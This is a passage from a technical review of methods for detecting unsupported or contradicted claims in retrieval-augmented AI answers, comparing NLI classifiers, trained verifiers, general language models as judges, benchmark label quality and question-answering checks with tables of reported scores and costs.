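### Ruled out or not mentioned

The entailment score alone cannot show whether a claim with a support of 0.04 contradicts the source or is not mentioned in it. *Logic Matters in Lightweight Hallucination Classification for RAG System* (Yang and Huang, 2026) gives an example. With the premise "I am a dog", the claim "I am a cat" scores 0.023 and "You are a cat" scores 0.022, although the premise contradicts only the first.

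To separate the two, a checker also needs the contradiction scores, C(i, j):

conflict(j) = max over i of C(i, j)

Schuster and colleagues compare the maximum support score with the maximum conflict score. If neither exceeds 0.5, the verdict is "not supported". Otherwise, the verdict is "entailed" if support is higher and "contradicted" if conflict is higher.

Most of the passages that go into these maxima are irrelevant to the claim, and each adds a chance of error. Suppose an irrelevant passage has a 1% chance of scoring above 0.5 for contradiction, and these errors are independent. With 100 such passages in a source, 63% of claims would get at least one false contradiction. A high support score that occurs by chance can instead get an unfaithful claim accepted.

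Classifiers are prone to false contradictions partly because their training data is often labeled on the assumption that both texts describe the same event, as with the two sunken boats. Suppose the source also reports that Norvik sold its bakery unit to another company in 2021. A classifier that treats the two sales as one may score that sentence as contradicting the claim that Norvik sold its cheese unit to Halden Foods in 2024.

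Two recent systems subtract contradiction from entailment, but they choose the passages differently. Oukelmoun and colleagues' system, HallDetect, divides the source into one, two, four, eight and sixteen parts, which gives at most 31 chunks of different sizes. It takes the highest entailment and the highest contradiction separately, so the two can come from different chunks. *Hallucination detection in retrieval-augmented language models by Z-number evidence fusion* (2026) describes a system that finds the chunk with the largest difference and takes both scores from there. These invented scores for one claim show the effect:

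| | Entailment | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Chunk 1 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Chunk 2 | 0.01 | 0.97 |

HallDetect gets 0.95 − 0.97 = −0.02 and flags the whole answer, because it flags any answer with a claim that scores zero or below. The other method uses only chunk 1, gets 0.94 and treats the claim as well supported. HallDetect has raised a false alarm if chunk 2 is about a different sale, but the other method has missed a real conflict if chunk 2 is an amendment that cancels the sale in chunk 1. The scores are the same in both cases, so a person has to read both chunks to tell which it is.

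HallDetect's rule can also treat an unsupported claim like a contradicted one. Oukelmoun and colleagues interpret a claim score near zero as "unsupported" and a clearly negative one as "contradicted". But a claim that the source never mentions might get 0.02 for entailment and 0.03 for contradiction. The difference, −0.01, triggers the same flag for the answer as a clear contradiction. The Z-number system handles this case better because it counts entailment as evidence for the claim and contradiction as evidence against it, while a neutral result only makes the verdict more uncertain.

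Adding contradiction scores barely changes the accuracy of a checker that only has to separate faithful from unfaithful summaries. When Laban and colleagues tried it with three classifiers, accuracy changed by between −0.4 and +1.0 points. But their test had only two labels, so it didn't measure whether a checker could tell a contradicted claim from an unsupported one.

### Correcting for noise within the source

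Chen and colleagues' method, HaluMap, tries to find the passages that cause false alarms before they do any damage. It first runs the classifier on every pair of sentences within the source. A document seldom contradicts itself, so if one sentence appears to conflict with many others, the likely cause is the classifier. HaluMap averages these scores for each source sentence and subtracts the average from that sentence's scores against the answer:

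corrected C(i, j) = C(i, j) − average contradiction of sentence i within the source

It corrects the entailment scores in the same way. If a source sentence averages 0.60 for contradiction within its own document and scores 0.65 against a claim, the corrected score is 0.05. If the sentence averages 0.02 instead, the corrected score is 0.63.

In one HaluMap example, a CNN report on the crash of Germanwings Flight 9525, a psychologist's remark appeared to contradict much of the article. The correction removed these false contradictions from the comparison with a faithful summary. But the same article shows how the assumption can fail. It reports that two magazines claim to have seen a video from inside the plane, and that a police spokesman calls those reports "completely wrong". When a source quotes opposing sides, HaluMap subtracts some real disagreement too, which could hide an error in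 the answer.

The gain from the correction is small. The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent, except for HaluEval, where it gives plain accuracy.

| Test | SummaC-ZS | HaluMap, uncorrected | HaluMap, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries, five sets | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.8 |
| HaluEval | 61.2 | 68.9 | 69.4 |
| LLM-AggreFact, ten sets of summaries and answers | 67.9 | 67.8 | 69.6 |

Chen and colleagues report an improvement of five points over earlier methods that need no training, but on news summaries HaluMap achieves most of that improvement without the correction. Uncorrected HaluMap uses the same formula as SummaC-ZS, so its different classifier probably explains that part. All these figures come from entailment scores. A version based on contradiction did about as well on the news summaries, at 74.9%, but Chen and colleagues give no uncorrected figure for comparison. The evidence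 that the correction fixes false contradictions is therefore mainly examples. The correction also takes a lot of computation for long documents, since a source of 100 sentences needs about 10,000 extra comparisons, though only once per source.

### Training the classifier on the task

Further training on examples of the task can also improve the classifier. *Overview of the SciHal25 Shared Task on Hallucination Detection for Scientific Content* (Li, Palfi and colleagues, 2025) describes SciHal, a 2025 competition that tested this on answers from Scopus AI, a research assistant made by the publisher Elsevier. Entrants received each claim with the abstracts meant to support it, and had to label the claim as entailed, contradicted or unverifiable. To get enough errors, the organisers had a language model alter about 65% of the claims before experts labelled them.

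In *From RAG to Reality*, Galimzianova, Boriskin and Arshinov (2025) compared a simple approach with more elaborate ones. They fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-large, a classifier already trained on several NLI collections, on the competition's data. The scores are weighted F1, which gives more weight to more common labels.

| Method | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3-large, trained further | 0.58 |
| ModernBERT-large, a newer classifier, trained further | 0.57 |
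| Second classifier using NLI scores and embedding similarities | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-8B, a general language model, with examples in the prompt | 0.45 |

On the final test, the DeBERTa entry scored 0.59 and came third. Schopf, Vladika and colleagues (2025) won with 0.62, using a majority vote of three classifiers trained in much the same way, as described in *Natural Language Inference Fine-tuning for Scientific Hallucination Detection*. They also prompted two general models. On the public half of the test, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.49 and GPT-4o scored 0.43, compared with 0.60 for the vote.

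Those general models are old now, and part of the gap may come from the labels. Schopf and colleagues found very similar claims labelled "contradicted" in some cases and "unverifiable" in others. A prompted model follows the written definitions, while a trained one can pick up the annotators' habits. The test claims came from the harder half of the data, on which two experts gave the same label only 55% of the time. Li and colleagues note that every test question also appeared in the training data with other claims, which may reward memorisation. An organisation that trains a classifier on its own labelled answers can get a more reliable score by testing it on questions that don't appear in the training set.

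After the further training, Galimzianova and colleagues' model still caught only 60% of the unverifiable claims in a development set, compared with 82% of the contradicted ones. A third of its errors were unverifiable claims that it accepted as entailed. Such a checker would be more likely to miss an invented detail, such as the 200 job cuts at Norvik, than a reversed number.

### When the evidence is in several passages

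Taking the maximum score over passages assumes that one of them supports the claim by itself. Yang and Huang show what happens when none does, using the claim "Capital of CountryA is CityA".

| Premise | Entailment score |
|---|---|
| CityA is a capital city. | 0.03 |
| CityA is a city of CountryA. | 0.12 |
| Both sentences together | 0.63 |

The highest score for any single passage is 0.12, so the checker would flag a claim that the source supports. Longer chunks solve the problem if the two sentences are neighbours, but not if they come from different documents. Schuster and colleagues partly address this by joining the highest-scoring passages and scoring them again, but only if some passage already scores above the threshold for entailment or contradiction. Their method would therefore probably never join these two sentences.

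Yang and Huang's method groups passages before any scoring:

1. Split the retrieved documents into chunks of up to 256 tokens and turn each chunk into a vector.
2. Link two chunks if the distance between their vectors is no more than the average distance.
3. Find the shortest path between every two chunks in this network, and count how many paths run over each link.
4. Start with the busiest link and merge the chunks at its ends into one group. Continue down the list, but skip any merger that would make a group longer than 1,024 tokens.

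The idea is that a busy link connects two clusters of related material, such as a passage about a football club's manager and one about the manager's playing career. The classifier then scores each group against the statement "The answer to [question] is: [answer]". A second model rates how relevant each group is to the answer, and these ratings, scaled to add up to 1, serve as weights:

S = r(1) × e(1) + … + r(K) × e(K)

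Here r(k) is the weight of group *k*, e(k) is its entailment score, and K is the number of groups. The checker accepts the answer if S is above 0.4. The weights reduce the influence of irrelevant groups, but a mistake in them can lead to a wrong verdict. If the group with both CityA sentences received only half the weight and the other groups scored near zero, S would be about 0.32 and the checker would flag the answer.

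The groups also depend on vector similarity, so passages about different things can end up together. For example, passages about two similar company sales could be grouped and seem to support a claim that mixes them up. A longer premise also contains more of the claim's words, which could mislead classifiers that rely on shared vocabulary.

For their main test, Yang and Huang used questions from the HotPotQA collection that need exactly two documents to answer. A language model wrote the wrong answers, and each checker saw either the right answer or a wrong one, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. HHEM and MiniCheck are publicly available verifiers with about 60 million and one billion parameters, respectively. TrueTeacher is a similar model with 11 billion.

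| Checker | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| HHEM alone | 52.9% |
| HHEM with grouping (small version) | 82.4% |
| MiniCheck alone | 80.6% |
| MiniCheck with grouping (larger version) | 85.6% |
| TrueTeacher alone | 84.8% |
| GPT-4o | 81.2% |

Grouping helps the weakest classifier most. MiniCheck gains five points, and TrueTeacher loses about one on the hardest questions. Grouping explains only part of HHEM's improvement, because the small version also includes a relevance model eight times the size of HHEM. Without grouping, the small version's accuracy on the hardest questions fell from 82.7% to 63.1%, which was still above HHEM's 52.5%.

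GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, the language models in the comparison, are several generations old, so the table doesn't show how the method compares with current ones. Results were also weaker on other tests, such as HaluEval, where both versions got 58% of verdicts right.

RAGTruth, a collection of language-model answers with human labels, is a more realistic test. It covers question answering, summaries and data-to-text, in which the model writes prose from structured records. The scores are F1, in per cent, for detecting answers that contain hallucinations. The last column comes from *Grounded in Context* (2025), by Gerner, Madvil and colleagues at Deepchecks, a company that makes evaluation software. Their method retrieves the most relevant passages for each claim before scoring it, and these results use the company's private classifier.

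| Task | HHEM alone | Yang and Huang, small version | Gerner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 31.9 | 85.8 | 90.1 |
| Summaries | 36.9 | 73.7 | 86.2 |
| Data-to-text | 78.3 | 41.0 | 72.2 |
| Overall | 54.3 | 72.2 | 83.1 |

The data-to-text result is worse than it looks. About 64% of those answers contain a hallucination, so a checker that flagged every answer would score 78.3, and HHEM did almost exactly that. Yang and Huang suggest that vectors are poor at matching the fields and values of a table. Gerner and colleagues also got their worst results on this task, which they attribute to the difficulty of splitting formatted data and a lack of such data in their training set.

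The overall scores also need caution. Yang and Huang's 72.2 doesn't match their results for the separate tasks, which have a plain average of 66.8. For HHEM and the other baselines, the overall score pools all the answers, which gives data-to-text more influence because it has the most hallucinations. With pooling, the small version would score about 55, barely more than HHEM. Gerner and colleagues' 83.1 uses plain averages over the tasks, and pooling would lower it to about 78. They report an overall score of 72 with publicly available models in place of the private classifier.

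## Choosing between a small classifier, a trained verifier and a general language model

The small NLI classifier has two alternatives. Trained verifiers, such as MiniCheck, are language models trained to decide whether a source supports a claim, and most have between one and thirty billion parameters. General language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, follow an instruction in the prompt and have no special training for the task. The best models of these two kinds now score nearly the same, so the choice usually depends on cost, the length of the source and which errors matter most.

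### How MiniCheck learned to check several facts at once

A sentence in an answer often contains two to four facts, and the evidence for each may be spread over several sentences of the source. Ordinary NLI training pairs rarely have this structure, so Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024), in *MiniCheck*, had GPT-4 write examples that do. Their first method starts from a claim, such as "Halden Foods bought Norvik's cheese unit, which had 300 workers" (an invented example).

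1. A language model splits the claim into its two facts, the purchase and the number of workers.
2. GPT-4 writes two sentences for each fact that support it only in combination. For the purchase, these might be "Norvik sold the unit to the highest bidder" and "Halden Foods made the highest bid".
3. GPT-4 writes a document that contains all four sentences in its own words. This document supports the claim.
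4. GPT-4 writes more documents, each with one of the four sentences left out. Without the sentence about Halden's bid, a reader can't tell who bought the unit, so the claim loses its support.
5. A program pairs the documents with the full claim and with smaller claims made from its facts. The document without the bid still supports "Norvik's cheese unit had 300 workers".

The model is trained on the same claim paired with a document that supports it and with a very similar one that does not, so shared words do not predict the label well. The second method starts from real documents. GPT-4 summarises part of a document in one sentence, and a program then removes the document's sentences one at a time to find which facts in the summary are no longer supported.

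The two methods produced 14,000 examples. Tang and colleagues added 21,000 from ANLI, a collection of NLI pairs that had fooled earlier models, and trained three small models on the mixture or on the new examples alone. They merged "contradicted" and "not supported" into one label because contradictions were rare in their test data. MiniCheck therefore gives answers B and C about Norvik the same label, so a user who has to tell them apart needs another verifier.

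### What LLM-AggreFact measures

Tang and colleagues also assembled LLM-AggreFact, now the standard test for this task. It originally combined ten datasets and now includes an eleventh, RAGTruth. The claims come from news summaries, summaries of meetings and interviews, answers by chatbots and search engines, and Wikipedia. Each claim is paired with a document and labelled by people as supported or unsupported. The score is balanced accuracy, calculated for each dataset and then averaged.

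In the original 2024 test, the largest MiniCheck model, with 770 million parameters, scored 74.7. GPT-4 scored 75.3, AlignScore 70.4 and SummaC-ZS 67.9. A model of the same design and size as MiniCheck, trained only on ANLI, scored 61.4, so MiniCheck's new training examples made a large difference.

Averaging over collections gives the small ones a lot of influence. RAGTruth has 16,371 of the 29,320 test claims and AggreFact-CNN, a set of news summaries, has 558, but each counts for one eleventh of the score. Only 57 of the AggreFact-CNN claims are unsupported. A verifier that catches one more of them gains 0.08 points overall, which is more than the current gap between first and second place.

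### Scores in November 2026

Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report that gap in *GauntletScore*, and they sell the system they tested. By mid-November 2026, "decision models" held the top five places on the public leaderboard. These models, which several companies released in 2026, answer a closed question with a probability and do not write text. The best of them, nimble-v4-max, has 27 billion parameters and scores 79.45. GauntletScore, which combines two unnamed decision models with an unnamed general model, scores 79.51.

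GauntletScore's lead means little, because the 95% interval for its result is about two points wide and the lead depends on AggreFact-CNN. Without that collection, nimble-v4-max leads 80.6 to 79.8.

Hobbs and Hinson also ran the three component models separately on a sample of 2,992 claims. This table gives the results in per cent.

| Verifier | Recall | False positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
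| First decision model | 67.8 | 10.5 | 78.7 |
| Second decision model | 66.6 | 11.0 | 77.8 |
| General language model | 79.5 | 20.3 | 79.6 |
| GauntletScore | 77.5 | 17.5 | 80.0 |

The two models have similar balanced accuracies but make different kinds of errors. Among 1,000 claims of which 100 are unsupported, the first decision model would miss about 32 unsupported claims and wrongly flag about 95 supported ones. The general model would miss about 20 and wrongly flag about 183. Someone checking a medical summary may accept the extra false alarms, while a company that checks every reply from a customer-service bot may not. Each model used only one prompt and one threshold, and changing either could shift the balance between misses and false alarms.

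Progress on this test looks slow. On the ten original collections, nimble-v4-max averages 78.4, only three points above GPT-4's score in 2024. On ExpertQA, a set of answers to experts' questions, GPT-4 scored 59.2, and the six best published systems now score between 59.0 and 60.6. Guessing would score 50. The labels may be part of the reason all these scores are similarly low.

### Wrong and ambiguous labels

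In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) looked for wrong labels and ambiguous claims among 1,749 claims from 14 collections, including all eleven in LLM-AggreFact. Four general language models judged every claim. If a model disagreed with the human label, other models examined its reasoning, and the researchers read the 344 claims where those models found the reasoning sound. They judged that 117 claims (6.7% of all 1,749) had the wrong label, 159 (9.1%) were ambiguous, and the model was wrong on the other 68.

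In one ambiguous case, the verdict depended on knowing that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United. In others, the document lacked a person's full name or a figure was rounded. The percentages do not apply to the complete collections, because Seo and colleagues had already removed about 45% of the claims as unclear or near copies of the source.

ClearFacts is a cleaner test, with the wrong labels corrected and the ambiguous claims left out. The cleanup changed how the models ranked. Before it, a seven-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck came second of nine models, with a macro F1 of 73.4, just ahead of OpenAI's o1 at 72.7. On ClearFacts, o1 came second with 85.4 and MiniCheck came fifth with 81.2.

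However, the cleaning may favour general models. Seo and colleagues reviewed a label only if at least one of four general models gave a different one, so a wrong label stayed in the test if all four models gave it too. They left those four models out of the ranking, but similar models probably make some of the same mistakes.

They also trained a verifier, ClearCheck, from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. Its training data combined 57,000 ANLI examples with 25,200 claims that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. A language model made these claims by taking a fact from one article, generating a question about it, answering the question from another article, and repeating the process. The extra claims raised the score on HoVer, a test of such multi-step claims, from 75.6 to 81.0, but raised the score on the LLM-AggreFact part of ClearFacts only from 80.8 to 81.1.

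In December 2025, Si, Wang and colleagues published the widest comparison on the cleaned labels in *FaithLens*. It covers about 1,200 claims from LLM-AggreFact's eleven collections and HoVer. FaithLens is also the name of their own eight-billion-parameter verifier.

| Verifier | Kind | Macro F1 | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | small classifier | 75.6 | not given |
| GPT-4o | general | 76.1 | $7.30 |
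| ClearCheck | trained | 80.1 | not given |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | trained | 80.7 | not given |
| o3 | general | 82.1 | $8.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | general | 84.4 | $1.20 |
| GPT-5.2 | general | 86.1 | $15.30 |
| FaithLens | trained | 86.4 | $0.10 |

GPT-5.2 is ten points ahead of GPT-4o here, so the slow progress on the original labels probably understates how much general models have improved. FaithLens and GPT-5.2 are effectively tied, since the 0.3-point gap between them is about four claims on a test of this size. ClearCheck beats MiniCheck on HoVer, by 80.3 to 74.9, but not in average score, so ClearCheck's training helps mainly when claims combine facts from different places.

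Smaller trained verifiers may also do well. *ThinknCheck* (April 2026) reports that a one-billion-parameter model that reasons in writing before its verdict scored 78.1 on LLM-AggreFact, against 77.4 for the seven-billion-parameter MiniCheck. Without the reasoning, the small model scored 57.5. But not every small verifier needs to reason. The 770-million-parameter MiniCheck scored 74.7 on the earlier version of the test without reasoning, and Seo and colleagues found that ClearCheck was equally accurate with and without it.

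*ThinknCheck* also reports a lead of almost 15 points over MiniCheck on SciFact, a set of scientific claims. That lead is doubtful because it depends on a MiniCheck score of 50.0, which is no better than guessing, whereas Seo and colleagues measured a macro F1 of 89.8 for the same model on their sample of SciFact.

### Cost, speed, length and reasons

At the prices in the *FaithLens* comparison, checking an answer with 40 claims costs about 50 cents with GPT-5.2 and a third of a cent with FaithLens. For a thousand answers a day, that comes to about $500 and $3. The $3 covers only the time when the graphics processor is working, at 80 cents an hour. Renting one all day would cost $19, about the same as checking 1,500 claims with GPT-5.2, so a general model can be cheaper for occasional checks.

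Small models are also fast. Based on the 2024 costs that Tang and colleagues report, MiniCheck judged about 12 claims a second and AlignScore about 14. The cost of FaithLens, which writes out its reasoning, implies fewer than three. General models can save time by judging many claims in one request. In *DR³-Eval*, a test of AI research agents by Xie, Xiong and colleagues (2026), grading a whole report, mostly with GPT-5.1, took about 90 seconds and cost about 10 cents.

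Long sources favour general models. In *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?*, Chen and Li (2026) trained four DeBERTa classifiers whose input limit of 512 tokens left room for the claim and at most eight pieces of evidence. The classifiers also never returned "not enough information" for any of the 7,890 claims, although it was the correct verdict for 501. A classifier with three labels may in practice use only two, so its users should check how often it returns each one.

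Decision models accept longer inputs but still lose accuracy as sources get longer. In Hobbs and Hinson's test, both decision models scored about 80 on sources under 200 words and about 74 to 75 on sources of 800 words or more, although the mix of collections also changes with length. On AggreFact-CNN, which has full-length articles and summaries of several sentences, they scored 67.1 and 65.8. The general model scored 75.0 on a sample of the same claims.

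Long claims are part of the problem there. GauntletScore caught 33 of the 57 unsupported summaries, while the first decision model caught 21, often because GauntletScore read the summary one sentence at a time. The decision model missed errors such as swapped sides and wrong times or quantities. Splitting sentences into smaller claims may not help a capable verifier. When Tang and colleagues divided single sentences into facts, GPT-4 gained 0.3 points and the 770-million-parameter MiniCheck lost 1.4, and checking cost two to four times as much.

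Small classifiers and MiniCheck don't explain their verdicts, though a program can still show which passage scored highest. ClearCheck can write out its reasoning, and *InFi-Check* (2026) tests whether verifiers can name the type of error. FaithLens adds a short explanation to its verdict. During training, it was rewarded when its explanation helped an untrained Llama model reach the right verdict. Si and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade the explanations, and FaithLens scored 90.4 out of 100 compared with 94.4 for GPT-5.2, but only explanations of correct verdicts were graded. A fluent explanation of a wrong verdict could mislead a reviewer, who should look for the quoted passage in the source.

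| | Small classifier | Trained verifier | General language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of 1,000 claims | about 2 cents | about 2 to 8 cents | about $1 to $13 |
| Long sources | must be cut into passages | accepted by some, with lower accuracy | best results |
| Verdicts | usually three | usually two | as instructed |
| Reasons | none | from some models | on request |
| Best use | large volumes, with labelled examples to train on | large volumes without such examples | long or complex sources, and few claims |

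A checker can also use a cheap verifier first and pass only the hard claims to an expensive one. The saving depends on how many claims the cheap verifier can settle. In GauntletScore, the two decision models settled a claim only if both predicted with high confidence that the source supported it. These decisions were right 98.7% of the time but covered just 20% of the claims, so the general model still read the other 80%. Hobbs and Hinson had set the system up for accuracy, and a looser rule would save more money but let more errors through.

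### When the judge remembers the claim

A general language model's training data includes much of what it is asked to check, so it may accept a memorized claim even if the source does not support it. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* by replacing the verb phrase in the premise with a random one. In one example, the original premise, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas", entails that he is a politician from Texas, but the altered premise, "George Bush resided in Texas", does not.

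They also asked each model, without any premise, whether the hypothesis was true. When a model had answered yes, it was about twice as likely to find entailment where there was none (1.9 times for LLaMA-65B, 2.2 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for PaLM-540B). The models seemed to use names to recall their training data. The measure is indirect, because a model can judge a statement true even if the statement was not in its training data.

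These models are now several generations old. McKenna and colleagues found the same weakness in GPT-4, but the factor of two needs retesting before it is applied to current models. Researchers still treat the problem as open. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) examines whether models such as GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite base their verdicts on the evidence, and trains a Llama model to do this better.

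A verifier can legitimately use its memory to understand the source, for example to recognize that "the Red Devils" means Manchester United. But it should not accept a claim about the team's last match just because the result is correct, if the source does not mention the match.

A user can test for this by giving the verifier true claims with an unrelated source. Every "entailed" verdict is then an error, and memory is the likely cause. Chen and Li include similar controls, removing the evidence or swapping it between claims. The user can also replace the names in both source and claim with labels such as "Company X" and see whether the verdict changes, although this removes knowledge that the verifier may need.

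### When the wording of the prompt changes the verdict

A general model's verdict can also depend on how the prompt is worded. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) had Claude 3 Opus reword each grading prompt four times. Five models then graded the same material using the original prompts and all four rewordings. In one task, the models rated groundedness, or how faithfully an answer follows from its evidence, from 1 to 5.

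Agreement between wordings on groundedness averaged 0.69 (Fleiss's kappa). Repeating an unchanged prompt gave 0.89 across all the grading tasks, and human graders using the reworded instructions reached 0.80. The models ranged from 0.55 for GPT-4o to 0.90 for Kimi-K2.5. Groundedness was the most stable of the eight qualities graded. The average over all eight was 0.40 in the detailed results, although the study's text gives an overall figure of 0.24.

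The models don't cause all of this disagreement. People who compared the wordings rated them 76 out of 100 for equivalence, so some may have differed slightly in meaning. On a five-point scale, a change from 4 to 5 also counts as a disagreement. But yes-or-no questions don't solve this problem, because yes-or-no judgments of dialogue quality agreed even less, with kappas between 0.26 and 0.39.

No prompt wording was best on every dataset, so there is little point in searching for a perfect one. Temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, and examples in the prompt matter more. At a temperature of 0.7, even an unchanged prompt gave a kappa of only 0.39, so a checker should keep the temperature close to zero if the model allows it. Seo and colleagues found that nine worked examples raised o1's score on ClearFacts from 85.4 to 88.7.

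For important claims, a checker can run several wordings and accept a verdict only if more than half of them agree. Subasic and colleagues tested five wordings on three datasets and found that majority verdicts matched human ratings better than the average of all five, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.63 against 0.54 to 0.55. None of the datasets tested groundedness. The rule also gives no verdict without a majority, which probably removes the hardest cases. In a document checker, claims without a majority are the ones to pass to a person.

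### The instruction defines the test

Many grading prompts set different tests, although rewording a prompt should leave the test unchanged. The factual-accuracy prompt in *DR³-Eval* is deliberately lenient. Under it, the judge should accept a statement if any part of it has relevant content in the source, or if it is a generalisation, extension or reasonable interpretation of the source. The judge should treat uncertain cases as true and reject a statement only if it directly contradicts the source, has no relevant content there, or cannot reasonably be inferred from it.

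Si and colleagues define faithfulness strictly. A claim c is faithful if an ordinary reader would agree that "According to the given doc, c is true". It fails if it contradicts or misinterprets the document, or can't be verified from it.

The two instructions give different results for the three answers about Norvik's sale of its cheese unit to Halden Foods.

| | Lenient instruction | Strict instruction |
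|---|---|---|
| A: Halden bought the unit from Norvik | accept | accept |
| B: Norvik bought the unit from Halden | reject, if the judge notices the reversal | reject |
| C: Norvik sold the unit to Halden and cut 200 jobs | accept | reject |

C passes the lenient test because its first half has support and the prompt accepts partial support. If an earlier step had split C into two claims, the one about job cuts might fail because it cannot be inferred from the source. B should fail because it directly contradicts the source. Even so, the lenient prompt is riskier for B, because the names and the sale are all relevant content and a judge that is unsure about the direction of the sale must answer "true".

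Xie and colleagues chose the lenient rule to keep grades stable. It suits comparisons of research agents, whose reports summarise and interpret many sources, and it rarely flags fair paraphrases as errors. But its scores do not show how often the sources entail a statement. Claude Sonnet 4's factual accuracy of 82 to 87% in *DR³-Eval* means that few of its statements clearly conflicted with their sources or had no basis in them. An unknown share of the other statements may contain details that the sources do not support.

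The strict rule is the better choice for contracts, medical records and other documents where an added detail can do harm. It will reject some harmless additions, and its two outcomes do not distinguish B from C. Running both prompts would distinguish them, but a claim about something the source never mentions would fail both tests, just as B does. To avoid this problem, a prompt can define all three verdicts and require the judge to quote the passage on which it based its choice.

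## Asking the source questions drawn from the answer

Every verifier described so far takes the claim as input and judges it. A checker can instead use an indirect query, a question that tests a claim without asking whether it is true. If an answer gives the price of Norvik's cheese unit as $45 million, the query is what the price was. A model, called the reader model here, finds the price in the source, and the checker compares it with the answer's figure. The reader model is never given the answer's figure, so it cannot just confirm it.

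### From a detail to a question

Suppose the source is again "Norvik sold its cheese unit to Halden Foods for $40 million in March 2024", and the answer is "Halden Foods bought Norvik's cheese unit for $45 million in March 2024 and cut 200 jobs". The check has four steps.

1. Pick a detail in the answer, such as "$45 million".
2. Write a question to which that detail is the reply, using the rest of the answer as context.
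3. Give the reader model the question and the source, but not the answer. It must reply from the source or report that the source has no reply.
4. Compare the reply with the detail.

| Detail in the answer | Question | Reply from the source | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | When did Halden Foods buy Norvik's cheese unit? | March 2024 | match |
| $45 million | How much did Halden Foods pay for Norvik's cheese unit? | $40 million | mismatch |
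| 200 | How many jobs did Halden Foods cut? | unanswerable | no reply |

The results correspond only roughly to entailed, contradicted and not supported, because a badly written question can also cause a mismatch, and a reader model can overlook a passage and wrongly classify the question as unanswerable.

Most methods then average the results. If match(i) is the similarity between detail *i* and the source's reply, from 0 to 1, the score for *n* details is

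score = [match(1) + … + match(n)] / n

Here the score is 1/3, or 0.33. As with claims, an average hides individual errors. The list of questions and replies is more useful than the score because the user can see from it that the figure in the source is $40 million.

### What each method changed

Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020) introduced QAGS in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*. FEQA, from the same year, works in much the same way. Both draw their questions from the summary, with names and key phrases as the expected answers. The 2021 survey *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* considers the two methods easier to interpret than entailment scores but computationally demanding.

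*QuestEval* (2021) added questions in the other direction, drawn from the source and answered from the summary. These catch omissions. If the answer were only "Halden Foods bought Norvik's cheese unit", it would pass an entailment test but leave the question "How much did Halden Foods pay?" unanswered. An omission does not make an answer unfaithful, however, so the two directions need separate scores. *QuestEval* combines them, and Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021) criticize it on these grounds in *QAFactEval*.

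Q², also from 2021, checks dialogue systems and changes the comparison step. Word matching gives "$40 million" and "forty million dollars" a low score, although they mean the same thing. Q² instead runs an NLI model, with the reply drawn from the source as the premise and the detail from the answer as the hypothesis.

Fabbri and colleagues developed QAFactEval by testing the parts of the procedure one at a time. They found that the choice of question-generation model and the handling of unanswerable questions mattered most. QAFactEval first tries to answer each question from the summary it came from, and drops the question if that fails. If a question passes this filter but can't be answered from the source, the detail it asks about scores zero. On the SummaC datasets, QAFactEval improved on earlier question-based methods by 14% and also beat the best entailment method.

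### How questions compare with entailment scores

*TRUE* (2022) compared twelve methods on eleven datasets of summaries, dialogue, paraphrases and fact-checking claims. The table gives the AUROC of the main methods. The large NLI model has 11 billion parameters and was trained on ANLI. Q² uses models of the same size to write questions, answer them and compare the answers.

| Method | Average of nine sets | Dialogue (DialFact) | Word-swapped pairs (PAWS) | BBC summaries |
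|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large NLI model | 0.815 | 0.777 | 0.864 | 0.779 |
| SummaC-ZS | 0.814 | 0.841 | 0.882 | 0.713 |
| Q² | 0.807 | 0.861 | 0.897 | 0.687 |
| QuestEval | 0.714 | 0.773 | 0.692 | 0.653 |
| First three combined | 0.860 | 0.904 | 0.912 | 0.766 |

The average leaves out two fact-checking collections because SummaC-ZS was trained on overlapping data. When they are included, the large NLI model averages 0.831 and Q² averages 0.814. Entailment was therefore slightly better overall, and it also needed fewer models.

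Q² did best on PAWS, where many of the pairs use the same words in a different order. In one pair, the source has Tommy Lee producing some tracks and Michael Beinhorn playing drums, and the other text swaps their roles, so "Who produced the tracks?" has a different answer in each text. Combining the methods helped because they tend to fail on different examples. *TRUE* examined cases that the combination got right and at least one method got wrong. Two of the three methods were right in 85% of them.

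None of the three reliably caught a small error in a mostly correct text. One source reported claims that a French politician's wife "was paid for fake work", and the generated text changed this to claims that she had worked illegally. Most of Q²'s questions had the same answer in both texts, so the score stayed high.

### PlainQAFact and medical summaries

A plain-language summary of a medical study often explains terms that the study's abstract leaves unexplained. A strict check against the abstract flags these explanations even when they are correct. *PLAINQAFACT* (You and Guo, 2025) presents a question-based method for such summaries. A small classifier labels each sentence as a simplification of the abstract or an added explanation. For explanations, the method supplements the abstract with passages from medical textbooks and StatPearls, a clinical reference work. Llama 3.1 then picks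 the details to ask about, smaller models write, filter and answer the questions, and an embedding-based measure compares the replies.

With the added passages, an explanation can pass because a textbook supports it, so a high score does not show that the summary is faithful to the abstract.

GPT-4o inserted the errors in the main test and might have left traces that a model could recognise. You and Guo therefore ran a second test on 200 summaries. A program replaced medical terms, such as the names of viruses or diseases, with related terms from a medical vocabulary, choosing replacements that made the new sentence contradict the original.

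| Method | AUROC on swapped terms |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, asked directly | 0.984 |
| PlainQAFact | 0.902 |
| QAFactEval | 0.894 |
| AlignScore | 0.759 |
| QuestEval | 0.660 |
| Llama 3.1, asked directly | 0.657 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.617 |

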